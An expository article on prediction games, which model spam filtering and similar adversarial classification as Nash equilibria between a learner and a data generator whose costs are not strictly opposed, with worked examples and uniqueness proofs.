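# Classifiers as Nash equilibria: games between a learner and an adversary whose costs are not strictly opposed

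## What problem is being solved, and what is an equilibrium classifier?

A prediction game is a mathematical model of the contest between a classifier and the people whose data it classifies. In the standard example, an email provider trains a spam filter on old messages labelled as spam or legitimate, then runs it on new mail. This kind of training relies on the assumption that old and new messages are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a rule that separates spam from legitimate mail well in the old messages should do about as well on the new ones.

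Spam breaks this assumption because spammers adapt to filters. Early filters worked well, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recounted in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), until spammers learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. Filter designers caught up, and spammers moved on to new tricks, but the old ones are still in use. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) relays a count by the security company Barracuda of phishing emails padded with harmless text, now hidden from the reader. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that by April 2025 language models were generating at least 51% of the spam in their dataset. Hao says in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers use them mainly to evade filters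 and clean up errors. Deep learning filters are also vulnerable. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2026) tested six of them against altered words, characters and sentences and against AI-generated paragraphs, and call these attacks a significant challenge.

Other fields have the same structure. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) mentions credit card fraudsters, who adjust how much they charge per transaction and per day, and the kind of business they charge it from, to avoid triggering an alert. Similarly, people who write network attack scripts do so with intrusion detection systems in mind.

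A spammer's next template depends on the classifier. An obvious remedy is to retrain often, or to use a learning method that tracks gradual change in the data. Dalvi and colleagues explain that tracking falls short because these methods allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

### The classifier

The filters in the core of this literature are linear. A program turns each message into a list of numbers $x$, for instance one entry per word in the vocabulary, with 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. The learner, the player who trains the filter, chooses a list of weights $w$ of the same length. The message's score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and the classifier $\text{sign}(w \cdot x)$ assigns class +1 (spam, blocked) to a positive score and class −1 (legitimate, delivered) to a negative one. Suppose "pills" has weight 3, "click"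 1 and "meeting" −2. A message with "pills" and "click" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. If the sender writes "p.i.l.l.s", the word no longer matches the vocabulary and the score drops to 1. If the sender also adds "meeting", the score drops to −1 and the filter delivers the message.

To choose $w$, the learner needs a measure of how badly a given $w$ does. Counting mistakes is the natural one, but the count stays flat while the weights move a little and then jumps, so it gives no direction in which to adjust them. Learners therefore use smoother penalties, called losses. Write $y$ for the true class and $z$ for the score. The two common choices are

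$$\text{logistic loss: } \log(1 + e^{-yz}), \qquad \text{hinge loss: } \max(0,\, 1 - yz).$$

The logistic and hinge losses are both close to zero when the score is well on the correct side, and both grow roughly in proportion to the size of the score when it is on the wrong side. For the spam message above ($y = +1$), the original score of 4 gives a logistic loss of about 0.02 and a hinge loss of 0. The disguise lowers the score to −1, which raises the losses to about 1.31 and 2.

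A filter can have a low loss on old mail and still misclassify new mail. Suppose the word "Geneva" occurs in three spam messages of a small training set and in no legitimate ones. Minimizing the loss alone would put a large weight on "Geneva", and the filter would block mail from people who live there. A regularizer counters this by adding a penalty on large weights, usually half the squared length of $w$, multiplied by a strength $\rho_L$ that the learner sets. Adding this penalty to the logistic loss gives regularized logistic regression, and adding it to the hinge loss gives the support vector machine (SVM). Training either one on unmodified old mail gives an i.i.d. baseline, which is an ordinary classifier trained as if future data came from the same distribution as the training data.

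### The game

In the technical sense, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a number for each player for every combination of choices. A prediction game has two players, a learner that picks $w$ and a data generator that picks a change to the data the classifier will meet. In the spam case, Brückner and colleagues treat all senders of mail, honest and abusive, as one data generator, because they study the conflict between recipient and senders, not rivalry among senders. The numbers are costs, which each player wants to keep low. The learner's cost rises with misclassified mail. The data generator's cost rises with blocked mail and also with changes to messages, since (as Dalvi and colleagues note) a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

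An invented example with three choices for each player shows the main concepts. The first number in each cell is the learner's cost and the second is the data generator's.

| | Leave mail unchanged | Disguise telltale words | Strip out the sales pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard filter** | 1, 6 | 6, 2 | 9, 7 |
| **Hardened filter** | 2, 7 | 3, 4 | 8, 8 |
| **Very cautious filter** | 5, 7 | 5, 8 | 6, 9 |

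A best response is the choice that gives a player the lowest cost, taking the other player's choice as fixed. The data generator's best response to the standard filter is to disguise the telltale words, which gives it a cost of 2 instead of 6 or 7. The learner's best response to disguised mail is the hardened filter, which gives it a cost of 3 instead of 6 or 5. Disguising is still the data generator's best response to the hardened filter, so neither player can lower its cost by changing its choice alone. A pair of choices with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and this pair is the only one in the table.

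A more pessimistic learner would compare the highest cost in each row. These are 9, 8 and 6, so it would pick the very cautious filter. This is the minimax choice, which minimizes the learner's cost under the most damaging change of the data. In this table, the most damaging change is stripping out the sales pitch. This gets spam past the filter but sells nothing, so a data generator that minimizes its own cost never makes that change. Faced with the very cautious filter, the data generator leaves the mail unchanged, and the learner's cost is 5, compared with 3 at the equilibrium.

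Minimax reasoning suits zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's cost is exactly the negative of the other's. In such a game, whatever hurts the learner most is what its opponent wants most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a small zero-sum table in which one player can secure a gain of at least 5 and the other can hold the loss to at most 5. The cell where these two cautious choices meet is also a Nash equilibrium. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam example from *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), by contrast, the filter's operator wants few errors and the spammer wants revenue, so their aims conflict but are not exact negatives of each other.

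The appropriate solution also depends on whether one player sees the other's choice before moving. In game theory, moves are "simultaneous" if neither player knows the other's choice when making its own, even if the moves happen at different times. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If one player has to lay the coin down in full view, the player who moves second always wins. If both coins stay covered, neither player has the advantage, but no pair of fixed choices is stable, and the only equilibrium has each player choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. If senders can inspect a spam filter before they write their messages, the appropriate solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the learner commits first and the data generator responds.

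### Training on data that answer back

In a real prediction game the choices are not three but infinitely many. The learner can pick any weights within some bounds, and the data generator can shift each message's list of numbers by any amount within its own bounds. The definition of equilibrium stays the same. Let $D$ be the training messages, $\dot{D}$ an altered version of them, and $\theta_L$ and $\theta_G$ the two players' costs. A pair $(w^*, \dot{D}^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

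$$\theta_L(w^*, \dot{D}^*) = \min_{w}\, \theta_L(w, \dot{D}^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_G(w^*, \dot{D}^*) = \min_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_G(w^*, \dot{D}).$$

The equation on the left describes ordinary training, except that the learner trains on $\dot{D}^*$ instead of the mail it collected. In the equation on the right, $\dot{D}^*$ is the collected mail, changed in the way that best serves the senders when they face the filter $w^*$. The adversary's changes are therefore a best response to the same classifier that the learner gets by training on the changed data. The weights $w^*$ define this equilibrium classifier.

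This is circular in the way that two simultaneous equations in two unknowns are circular. Senders can respond to a filter they have not seen if both players know both cost functions, because each can then work out the same solution in advance. The altered messages $\dot{D}^*$ exist only inside the computation. They are a forecast, made by altering old mail, of the new mail that will arrive after both players have made their choices. Brückner and colleagues warn against mistaking them for test data, which is the new mail itself.

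The idea grew out of a decade of worst-case methods. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimized the highest misclassification probability that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, looked for classifiers that still work well when input features disappear after training. They argued that ordinary regularization spreads weight across features but is too generic to protect against this. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had given the two sides separate costs and considered Nash equilibria, but judged them intractable in general because the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different messages, and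 the number of ways to sort those into spam and non-spam has 309 digits. They settled for one round of the contest, in which the adversary makes its best response to an ordinary filter and the learner then makes its best response to that. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer avoided enumerating classifiers by working with continuous weights, continuous changes to the data and convex (bowl-shaped) costs, which allowed them to use calculus instead. They stated conditions for a single equilibrium and gave an algorithm to find it. Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 work by all three replaced the theorem with one that has stricter conditions, added a second algorithm, and developed two concrete classifiers, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine.

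### When it is rational to play the equilibrium

The definition does not guarantee that real senders will choose $\dot{D}^*$, and if they choose something else, $w^*$ may be the wrong filter. Brückner and colleagues give four assumptions under which playing the equilibrium is rational.

1. **Both players act simultaneously.** Brückner and colleagues defend this for email and credit cards on the ground that companies do not publish full documentation of their defences, so a model in which the adversary sees everything is usually too pessimistic. They accept that it fails where the data generator can learn about the filter before acting. If the learner can keep adding the senders' latest moves to its training data and updating the filter, they would model the contest as the same simultaneous game played over and over.

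2. **Both players know both cost functions and all the available choices.** Dalvi and colleagues made the same assumption and called it unlikely to hold in practice, though they thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's costs. A provider does not see a spammer's accounts.

3. **Both players are rational, in the sense that each seeks its own lowest cost.** Brückner and Scheffer point out the risk. An adversary willing to hurt itself in order to hurt the learner can make the equilibrium choice worse than the minimax choice. In the table above, a sender who strips out the sales pitch anyway costs the hardened filter 8 and the very cautious filter only 6.

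4. **The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.** Some games have several, and then a player who knows everything about the game may still not know what to do. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare each alone. Both going for the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both going for hares, but a hunter who goes for the deer while the other goes for a hare comes home with nothing. The same can happen in a prediction game: if the learner trains for one equilibrium and the senders write for another, either side's cost can be arbitrarily high. Whether a prediction game has a single equilibrium depends on the losses, on the weight each player gives to each message, and on how strongly the two regularizers restrain the players.

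## In what sense are the learner's and the data generator's costs not opposed?

The costs of an email provider and a spammer are only partly opposed. When spam gets past the filter, the provider loses and the spammer gains. But a zero-sum model cannot represent outcomes that are bad for both sides, such as a blocked job offer or a sales pitch so heavily disguised that nobody can read it.

### The two cost functions

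Both players care about their costs on future mail. Old mail comes from one probability distribution, the data generator's changes turn it into another, and a player's true cost is an average over the second one. Neither player can compute that average, because neither knows the distributions. Brückner and colleagues therefore estimate it from the $n$ training messages, by working out what each would look like after the same changes. Message $x_i$ becomes $\dot{x}_i$ and keeps its class $y_i$. The two costs are

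$$\theta_L(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \ell_L(w \cdot \dot{x}_i,\, y_i) + \rho_L\, \Omega_L(w),$$

$$\theta_G(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\, \ell_G(w \cdot \dot{x}_i,\, y_i) + \rho_G\, \Omega_G(D, \dot{D}).$$

Each player's choice affects the other's cost only through the score $w \cdot \dot{x}_i$, which appears in both lines. Each player has its own loss, $\ell_L$ or $\ell_G$. The cost factors $c_{L,i}$ and $c_{G,i}$ set how much message $i$ matters to each player. Each player's factors are positive and sum to 1.

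The last term in each line is the regularizer. For the learner, $\Omega_L(w)$ is again half the squared length of $w$. For the data generator, $\Omega_G(D, \dot{D})$ is half the squared distance between $x_i$ and $\dot{x}_i$, averaged over the messages. If a sender swaps one word for another, two entries change by 1 each, so the squared distance is 2 and the swap adds $\rho_G/n$ to the data generator's cost. When $\rho_G$ is very large, the senders change almost nothing, and the learner's task is essentially ordinary training.

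The learner still needs a regularizer even though it trains on a forecast of the senders' changes because, according to Brückner and colleagues, $\dot{D}$ is not the test data. It consists of rewritten old messages, and coincidences in the old sample, such as the three spam messages that happened to mention "Geneva", can survive the rewriting.

### Three departures from strict opposition

The costs are antagonistic only if $\theta_G = -\theta_L$ for every filter and every change of the data. The regularizers already rule this out. When a spammer garbles a message, it becomes less persuasive, but the provider does not gain what the spammer loses. The spammer also gains nothing when the provider incurs a penalty for large weights.

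Another reason the costs are not strictly opposed is that the data generator includes honest senders, so it loses whenever the filter blocks a message, spam or not. Brückner and colleagues therefore start by giving the data generator a loss of 1 for a blocked message and 0 for a delivered one. The learner's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

| | Learner's loss | Data generator's loss |
|---|---|---|
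| **Spam, blocked** | 0 | 1 |
| **Spam, delivered** | 1 | 0 |
| **Legitimate, blocked** | 1 | 1 |
| **Legitimate, delivered** | 0 | 0 |

On spam the two losses always add up to 1, so one side's improvement is exactly the other's setback. On legitimate mail the losses are identical. (The smooth losses that replace these counts in the actual classifiers keep the agreement on legitimate mail, but on spam they no longer add up to a constant.)

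In the forecast $\dot{D}$, the data generator therefore lowers the scores of legitimate messages as well as spam. Honest senders adapt to filters too. For example, a shop might drop "free" from the subject line of its newsletter. Lower scores for legitimate messages help the learner, whereas an adversary that aimed only to raise the learner's loss would make legitimate mail look more like spam.

Brückner and Scheffer handled this differently in 2009. Their adversary's loss was high whenever the filter was right, so in their model it wanted legitimate mail blocked. In their experiments, the adversary could alter only spam, so this preference had no effect on what it did.

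Finally, the cost factors can differ. For a provider that deletes detected spam, each missed message takes up storage in proportion to its size, whereas a spammer cares about revenue. Suppose one spam message is nine times the size of another, and both earn the spammer the same. The provider's factors are 0.9 and 0.1, while the spammer's are 0.5 and 0.5. A zero-sum model would have the spammer work hardest to disguise the large message, because that hurts the provider most, but a real spammer has no such preference. Brückner and colleagues add that costs may vary widely among the many senders whom the model merges into one player, and the data generator's factors can reflect this.

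The costs can also be less than strictly opposed outside email. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) gives the example of a pharmacologist who predicts whether a drug therapy will succeed against a virus. The virus mutates and becomes resistant, which undermines the prediction, but natural selection favours viruses that survive, regardless of whether the prediction is accurate.

### Separate utilities in 2004

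Dalvi and colleagues had already given each side its own objective, stated as a utility to maximize instead of a cost to minimize. The classifier receives a utility $U_C$ that depends on its verdict and the true class, minus a cost for each feature it measures. The adversary receives a utility $U_A$ that depends on the same two things, minus a cost $W(x, x')$ for turning message $x$ into $x'$.

In the spam experiments, the classifier's and the adversary's payoffs are far from opposed. The classifier gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The adversary gains 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing otherwise, so it gains nothing from the classifier's most heavily penalized mistake. In one scenario, the adversary can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, so adding more than 20 is never worthwhile. In another,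 each added character costs it 0.1, and in a third it can replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each.

The filter is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence for spam word by word and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. For each message that the filter would block, the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. It makes those changes only if their cost is less than the gain from delivery, and otherwise sends the message as it is. For each message received, the improved classifier identifies the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities.

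Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any tampering. Once the adversary could add words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware classifier missed 93. Synonym substitution was harder for the adversary-aware classifier, which missed 164 messages, while naive Bayes missed 408. The adversary in these tests behaved exactly as the classifier assumed, so the results are best read as showing how much a correct assumption helps. Part of that assumption is that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied attackers who first have to reverse-engineer the filter.

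In the word-adding scenario, the adversary served its own interests in a way that also made it easier for the learner to recognize legitimate mail. The adversary-aware classifier blocked no legitimate messages, whereas naive Bayes on untouched mail blocked 2. Dalvi and colleagues explain that this adversary rarely sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

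When the two sides kept taking turns in the word-adding scenario, their strategies cycled. The adversary padded its spam with innocent-looking words, the next filter stopped treating those words as innocent, the adversary dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. The classifier's utility alternated between two values. Responding to the opponent's last move does not necessarily lead to an equilibrium, even when both players have well-defined interests.

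### Planning for the worst case

Most of the work between 2004 and 2009 dropped the adversary's separate account. A minimax classifier needs only the learner's cost and a list of the changes that the adversary is able to make:

$$w_M = \arg\min_{w}\, \max_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_L(w, \dot{D}).$$

In Globerson and Roweis's model, the imagined adversary may set up to $K$ features of each message to zero, and it deletes the ones that most help to classify the message correctly. The filter in our example has weight 3 for "pills", 1 for "click" and −2 for "meeting". If $K = 1$, the adversary deletes "pills" from a spam message with "pills" and "click", and the score falls from 4 to 1. In a legitimate message with "meeting" and "click", it deletes "meeting", and the score rises from −1 to 1, so the filter blocks the message. The learner then chooses the weights that minimize the total hinge loss after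 all these deletions, plus the usual regularizer. Globerson and Roweis showed that this whole problem, including the deletions, reduces to a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that existing software can solve.

In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues extended the idea to any change that leaves the true class intact, as long as a program can find the most damaging one efficiently. They call such changes invariances. Writing "V1agra" for "Viagra" is one, though they point out that enough small edits would turn "Viagra" into "diagram". For spam, they let the adversary multiply the counts of up to $K$ words by factors between, say, 0.5 and 1.5. Allowing factors from 0 to 1 gives feature deletion as a special case. Their SVM for invariances repeatedly searches for the variant of each message on which the current classifier does worst and trains on that,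 so it does not have to list every possible variant.

These methods improve on ordinary training. Trained on only 50 messages from a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, Globerson and Roweis's classifier beat a standard SVM even when nobody deleted any terms. They suggest that the mail had changed over time or that the SVM had overfitted.

The weakness is that the imagined adversary has no interests of its own. It uses its whole budget of $K$ changes on every message, however much those changes would hurt a real sender. It also attacks legitimate mail, as in the "meeting" example, though no honest sender would do so. As a result, the learner moves weight away from informative words to guard against changes that nobody would make. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 pixels at random from each test image of a 4 or a 7, and the classifier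 did best when they trained it against an adversary with only 25 deletions. Random deletion is milder than a spammer's choices, so the ratio does not carry over to email, but the result shows that a worst-case adversary with the true number of changes can be too strong to train against.

A short argument makes the trade-off exact. Call the cost that the minimax classifier guarantees $v$, so $v = \max_{\dot{D}} \theta_L(w_M, \dot{D})$. Then for any Nash equilibrium $(w^*, \dot{D}^*)$,

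$$\theta_L(w^*, \dot{D}^*) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_L(w^*, \dot{D}).$$

The left inequality holds because the equilibrium classifier $w^*$ is the learner's best response to $\dot{D}^*$. When the senders play the equilibrium, its cost is therefore no higher than that of the minimax classifier $w_M$, which never exceeds $v$. The right inequality holds because no filter has a lower worst-case cost than $w_M$. In the invented game with three filters, the three numbers are 3, 6 and 8. If the senders are willing to hurt themselves in order to hurt the learner, the cost of $w^*$ can exceed $v$.

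Brückner and Scheffer call senders of this last kind irrational, but they could also be rational senders whose costs the model gets wrong. Brückner's thesis mentions denial-of-service attackers, who flood a server with resource-intensive requests to block it for as long as possible. Their goal is the damage itself, so a suitable $\theta_G$ would include it. Correcting $\theta_G$ this way only helps when the kind of adversary is known. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that without any information about the adversary's goals, the minimax classifier still gives the lowest upper bound on the learner's cost.

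### When the difference matters

Costs that are not strictly opposed do not always call for new methods. Suppose that the data generator's loss is exactly the negative of the learner's, $\ell_G = -\ell_L$, that the cost factors are equal, and that each player keeps its own regularizer. Write $S(w, \dot{D})$ for the learner's weighted sum of losses. The costs are

$$\theta_L = S(w, \dot{D}) + \rho_L \Omega_L(w), \qquad \theta_G = -S(w, \dot{D}) + \rho_G \Omega_G(D, \dot{D}).$$

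They add up to the two regularization terms, so the game is not zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer nevertheless proved that if it has a unique Nash equilibrium, this equilibrium is the minimax solution of a single joint cost,

$$\theta_0(w, \dot{D}) = S(w, \dot{D}) + \rho_L \Omega_L(w) - \rho_G \Omega_G(D, \dot{D}).$$

The proof works because a player's best response does not depend on added cost terms the player cannot influence. The learner's cost is $\theta_L = \theta_0 + \rho_G \Omega_G(D, \dot{D})$, and the extra term does not contain $w$, so the weights that minimize $\theta_L$ against a given $\dot{D}$ are the ones that minimize $\theta_0$. Likewise, the data generator's cost is $\theta_G = -\theta_0 + \rho_L \Omega_L(w)$, and the extra term does not contain $\dot{D}$, so the data generator's best response is to maximize $\theta_0$. The original game therefore has the same equilibria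 as the zero-sum game in which the learner minimizes $\theta_0$ and the data generator maximizes it.

It remains to show that an equilibrium of this zero-sum game is a minimax solution. At an equilibrium,

$$\theta_0(w^*, \dot{D}^*) = \min_{w} \theta_0(w, \dot{D}^*) \le \min_{w} \max_{\dot{D}} \theta_0(w, \dot{D}) \le \max_{\dot{D}} \theta_0(w^*, \dot{D}) = \theta_0(w^*, \dot{D}^*).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every step is an equality and $w^*$ attains the minimax value. If another filter $w'$ also attained it, then by the same reasoning $(w', \dot{D}^*)$ would be a second equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness. So if there is exactly one equilibrium, computing the minimax solution of $\theta_0$ finds it.

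The joint cost is the learner's own cost minus $\rho_G \Omega_G$, and subtracting this term changes the classifier. The term penalizes the imagined adversary for every change, so the adversary makes only those whose damage exceeds the penalty. Brückner and Scheffer remark that their algorithm for $\theta_0$ is very similar to that of Teo and colleagues. The two algorithms differ mainly in what they optimize.

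The proof also gives a test for other cost functions. If one player's cost plus some positive multiple of the other's equals a function of $w$ alone plus a function of $\dot{D}$ alone, the game has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game, and minimax methods are enough to find them.

Separate regularizers always pass the test, since each depends on only one player's choice. A shared interest in legitimate mail passes if senders cannot alter legitimate mail, because the losses on those messages then depend on $w$ alone. If honest senders can adapt, the sum contains a loss that depends on both $w$ and $\dot{x}_i$, and in general this loss cannot be separated into one term for each player's choice. Different cost factors fail the test unless the two players' factors are proportional on all the messages that the data generator can change. In the two-spam example, the factors fail because 0.9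 and 0.1 are not proportional to 0.5 and 0.5.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, used the same device on a different game. Their defender incurs a cost for false alarms and their attacker is indifferent to them, but this cost depends only on the classifier, so the attacker's best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game. The harm to the defender can also differ from the attacker's reward. In their model both occur whether or not the defender detects the attack, so the difference depends only on the attack and does not affect the defender's best responses. They consider this assumption reasonable for fake news or malicious apps, which do their damage before anyone removes them, but not for spam, where a blocked message earns the sender nothing. With spam, any difference between the sender's gain and the recipient's harm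 arises only if the filter lets the message through, so it depends on both players' choices and can affect their best responses.

Brückner and Scheffer's experiments fit this pattern. With equal cost factors and an adversary that could alter only spam, the minimax solution of the joint cost did slightly better than the equilibrium for separate losses on one collection of emails, and about as well on the other. The equilibrium classifier did better when Brückner and Scheffer charged the provider for storage by message size and gave every spam message the same value to the spammer.

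## When does the game have exactly one Nash equilibrium?

A provider can train an equilibrium classifier only if an equilibrium exists, and doing so is safe only if the senders calculate the same equilibrium. Shared interests can be as much of an obstacle to this as conflicting ones. For example, a game can have three equilibria even when it has only one legitimate message and the two players agree completely on it.

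### One message, three equilibria

In this invented example, the filter measures one feature of the message, say how formal its wording is. The scale runs in both directions from 0, which stands for average formality, and the original message is at $x = 0$. The sender can move it to another value $x'$. The learner picks a single weight $w$, so the score is $z = w x'$. A positive weight counts formal wording as a sign of spam, and a negative weight counts casual wording as one. Since the message is legitimate, both players want a low score, and both have the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{z})$. With the usual regularizers, their costs are

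$$\theta_L = \log(1 + e^{w x'}) + \tfrac{\rho_L}{2} w^2, \qquad \theta_G = \log(1 + e^{w x'}) + \tfrac{\rho_G}{2} x'^2.$$

When $\rho_L$ and $\rho_G$ are both 0.25, the game has more than one equilibrium. If the filter ignores formality, the sender has no reason to change the wording, and if the wording is average, the learner has no reason to give formality any weight, so $(w, x') = (0, 0)$ is an equilibrium. If the filter instead penalizes formal wording with a weight of 1.048, the sender's best response is casual wording at −1.048, and the learner's best response to that wording is a weight of 1.048, so this is also an equilibrium. Reversing both signs gives another, in which the filter penalizes casual wording and the sender writes formally. The table gives the learner's cost first and the data generator's second.

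| | Casual (−1.048) | Average (0) | Formal (1.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalize formal wording (1.048)** | 0.425, 0.425 | 0.830, 0.693 | 1.524, 1.524 |
| **Ignore formality (0)** | 0.693, 0.830 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.693, 0.830 |
| **Penalize casual wording (−1.048)** | 1.524, 1.524 | 0.830, 0.693 | 0.425, 0.425 |

Both players prefer either signal to no signal, but neither can tell which one the other will choose. If the learner trains for casual wording and the sender writes formally, each has a cost of 1.524, more than twice what it would be if both ignored formality.

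Stronger regularizers remove the problem, and in this example the exact threshold is easy to find. Assume that both players choose from ranges so wide that the ends never matter. Write $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1+e^z)$ for the slope of the loss, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at $z = 0$. Each cost is strictly convex in its player's own choice, so a choice is a best response exactly when the derivative is zero:

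$$\sigma(z)\, x' + \rho_L w = 0, \qquad \sigma(z)\, w + \rho_G x' = 0.$$

Solving the left equation for $w$ and inserting the result into the right one gives

$$x' \left( \rho_L \rho_G - \sigma(z)^2 \right) = 0.$$

Either $x' = 0$, which makes $w = 0$ as well, or $\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\rho_L \rho_G}$. In the second case, the left equation gives $w$ and $x'$ opposite signs, so $z$ is negative, $\sigma(z) < 1/2$, and $\rho_L \rho_G < 1/4$. Conversely, any product below 1/4 gives exactly one negative score $z$, which yields two mirror-image equilibria. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, $w = x' = 0$, when $\rho_L \rho_G \geq 1/4$, and several otherwise.

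### Why at least one equilibrium exists

Existence requires much less than uniqueness. Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one equilibrium under three conditions:

1. Both losses are convex functions of the score and have continuous second derivatives.
2. Both regularizers are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and they too have continuous second derivatives.
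3. The set of weights open to the learner and the set of altered data open to the data generator are non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains every point between two of its members, and a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary.

The last step of the proof relies on a textbook theorem. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) proves it for general games, and the proof is shorter here because strong convexity rules out ties.

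Given any pair $(w, \dot{D})$, we can replace each player's choice with the best response to the other's. A best response exists because a continuous cost has a minimum on a compact set. It is unique because, if two choices shared the lowest cost, strong convexity would give their midpoint a lower one. It also varies continuously with the other player's choice. Suppose that the altered data approach $\dot{D}$ and the learner's best responses approach some $\bar{w}$ that is not the best response to $\dot{D}$. Then some $v$ has a strictly lower cost than $\bar{w}$ against $\dot{D}$. By continuity, $v$ also has a lower cost than the learner's best responses once the data are close enough to $\dot{D}$, which is a contradiction.

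The replacement rule is thus a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every such map has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. In one dimension, this is because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. At a fixed point, each player's choice is the best response to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Sakos allows for ties and therefore uses Kakutani's theorem, which covers maps that can assign several values to one point.

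Matching pennies shows why each player's choices must form a convex set. A player can choose only heads or tails, with nothing in between, and the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Spam filtering has the same problem, since a message either contains a word or does not. The model therefore lets the data generator choose values between 0 and 1. Brückner and colleagues expect this freedom to make the learner more defensive than it should be, though less defensive than a worst-case learner.

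The game about formal wording meets all three conditions, so they cannot be enough for uniqueness.

### Rosen's condition

The tool for proving uniqueness comes from economics. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, extended to games a familiar fact about single functions. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum because its slope keeps increasing, so it cannot be zero in two places. A game has several cost functions, so Rosen stacked the players' gradients into one vector, the pseudo-gradient. With $a = (w, \dot{D})$ for the two choices together, it is

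$$g_r(a) = \begin{pmatrix} r_0 \nabla_w\, \theta_L(a) \\ r_1 \nabla_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_G(a) \end{pmatrix},$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are fixed positive numbers. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive number does not change its best responses, so anyone proving uniqueness may pick whichever values of $r$ make the proof work.

The equilibrium is unique if the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone, which means that for any two different points $a$ and $a'$,

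$$(g_r(a) - g_r(a')) \cdot (a - a') > 0.$$

The proof is short, and Sakos gives a version of it for a slightly stronger condition. At an equilibrium $a^*$, no player can lower its own cost with a permitted step, so $g_r(a^*) \cdot (a - a^*) \ge 0$ for every permitted $a$. Suppose that $a'$ is a second equilibrium. Then $g_r(a^*) \cdot (a' - a^*) \ge 0$ and $g_r(a') \cdot (a^* - a') \ge 0$. Adding these gives $(g_r(a^*) - g_r(a')) \cdot (a^* - a') \le 0$, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

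Checking every pair of points directly is impractical, so Rosen also gave a test that can be applied one point at a time. It uses the pseudo-Jacobian $J_r(a)$, which is the matrix of derivatives of $g_r$. If $J_r(a)$ is positive definite at every $a$, meaning that $u^\top J_r(a)\, u > 0$ for every nonzero vector $u$, then $g_r$ is strictly monotone. This is because the change in $g_r$ between two points is the sum of its small changes along the line segment between them, and each small change has a positive inner product with the direction of the segment.

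Sakos uses rock-paper-scissors to show where the positive amount in the monotonicity condition comes from. In the plain game, which is zero-sum, the expression in that condition is always 0 because the two players' contributions cancel. Adding a regularizer, which penalizes each player by $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared length of its own strategy vector, raises the expression to $\mu$ times the squared distance between the two points, so the regularizers alone make the equilibrium unique.

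In the game about formal wording, the players' interests in the score do not cancel. With $r_0 = r_1 = 1$, the pseudo-Jacobian at $(0, 0)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho_L & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & \rho_G \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries come from the shared loss. They are small enough for the matrix to be positive definite only if $\rho_L \rho_G > 1/4$.

### The proof for prediction games

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer's uniqueness result is Theorem 8 of their paper. The proof starts by replacing the data generator with $n$ players, one for each message, who all have the same cost $\theta_G$. This does not change the equilibria, because the cost is smooth and convex in the altered data and each message has its own set of permitted changes. So if no change to a single message can lower the cost, no combination of changes can. The split allows a separate scaling factor for each message. The proof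 uses $r_0 = 1$ for the learner and $r_i = c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$ for message $i$, which cancels the difference between the learner's and the data generator's cost factors.

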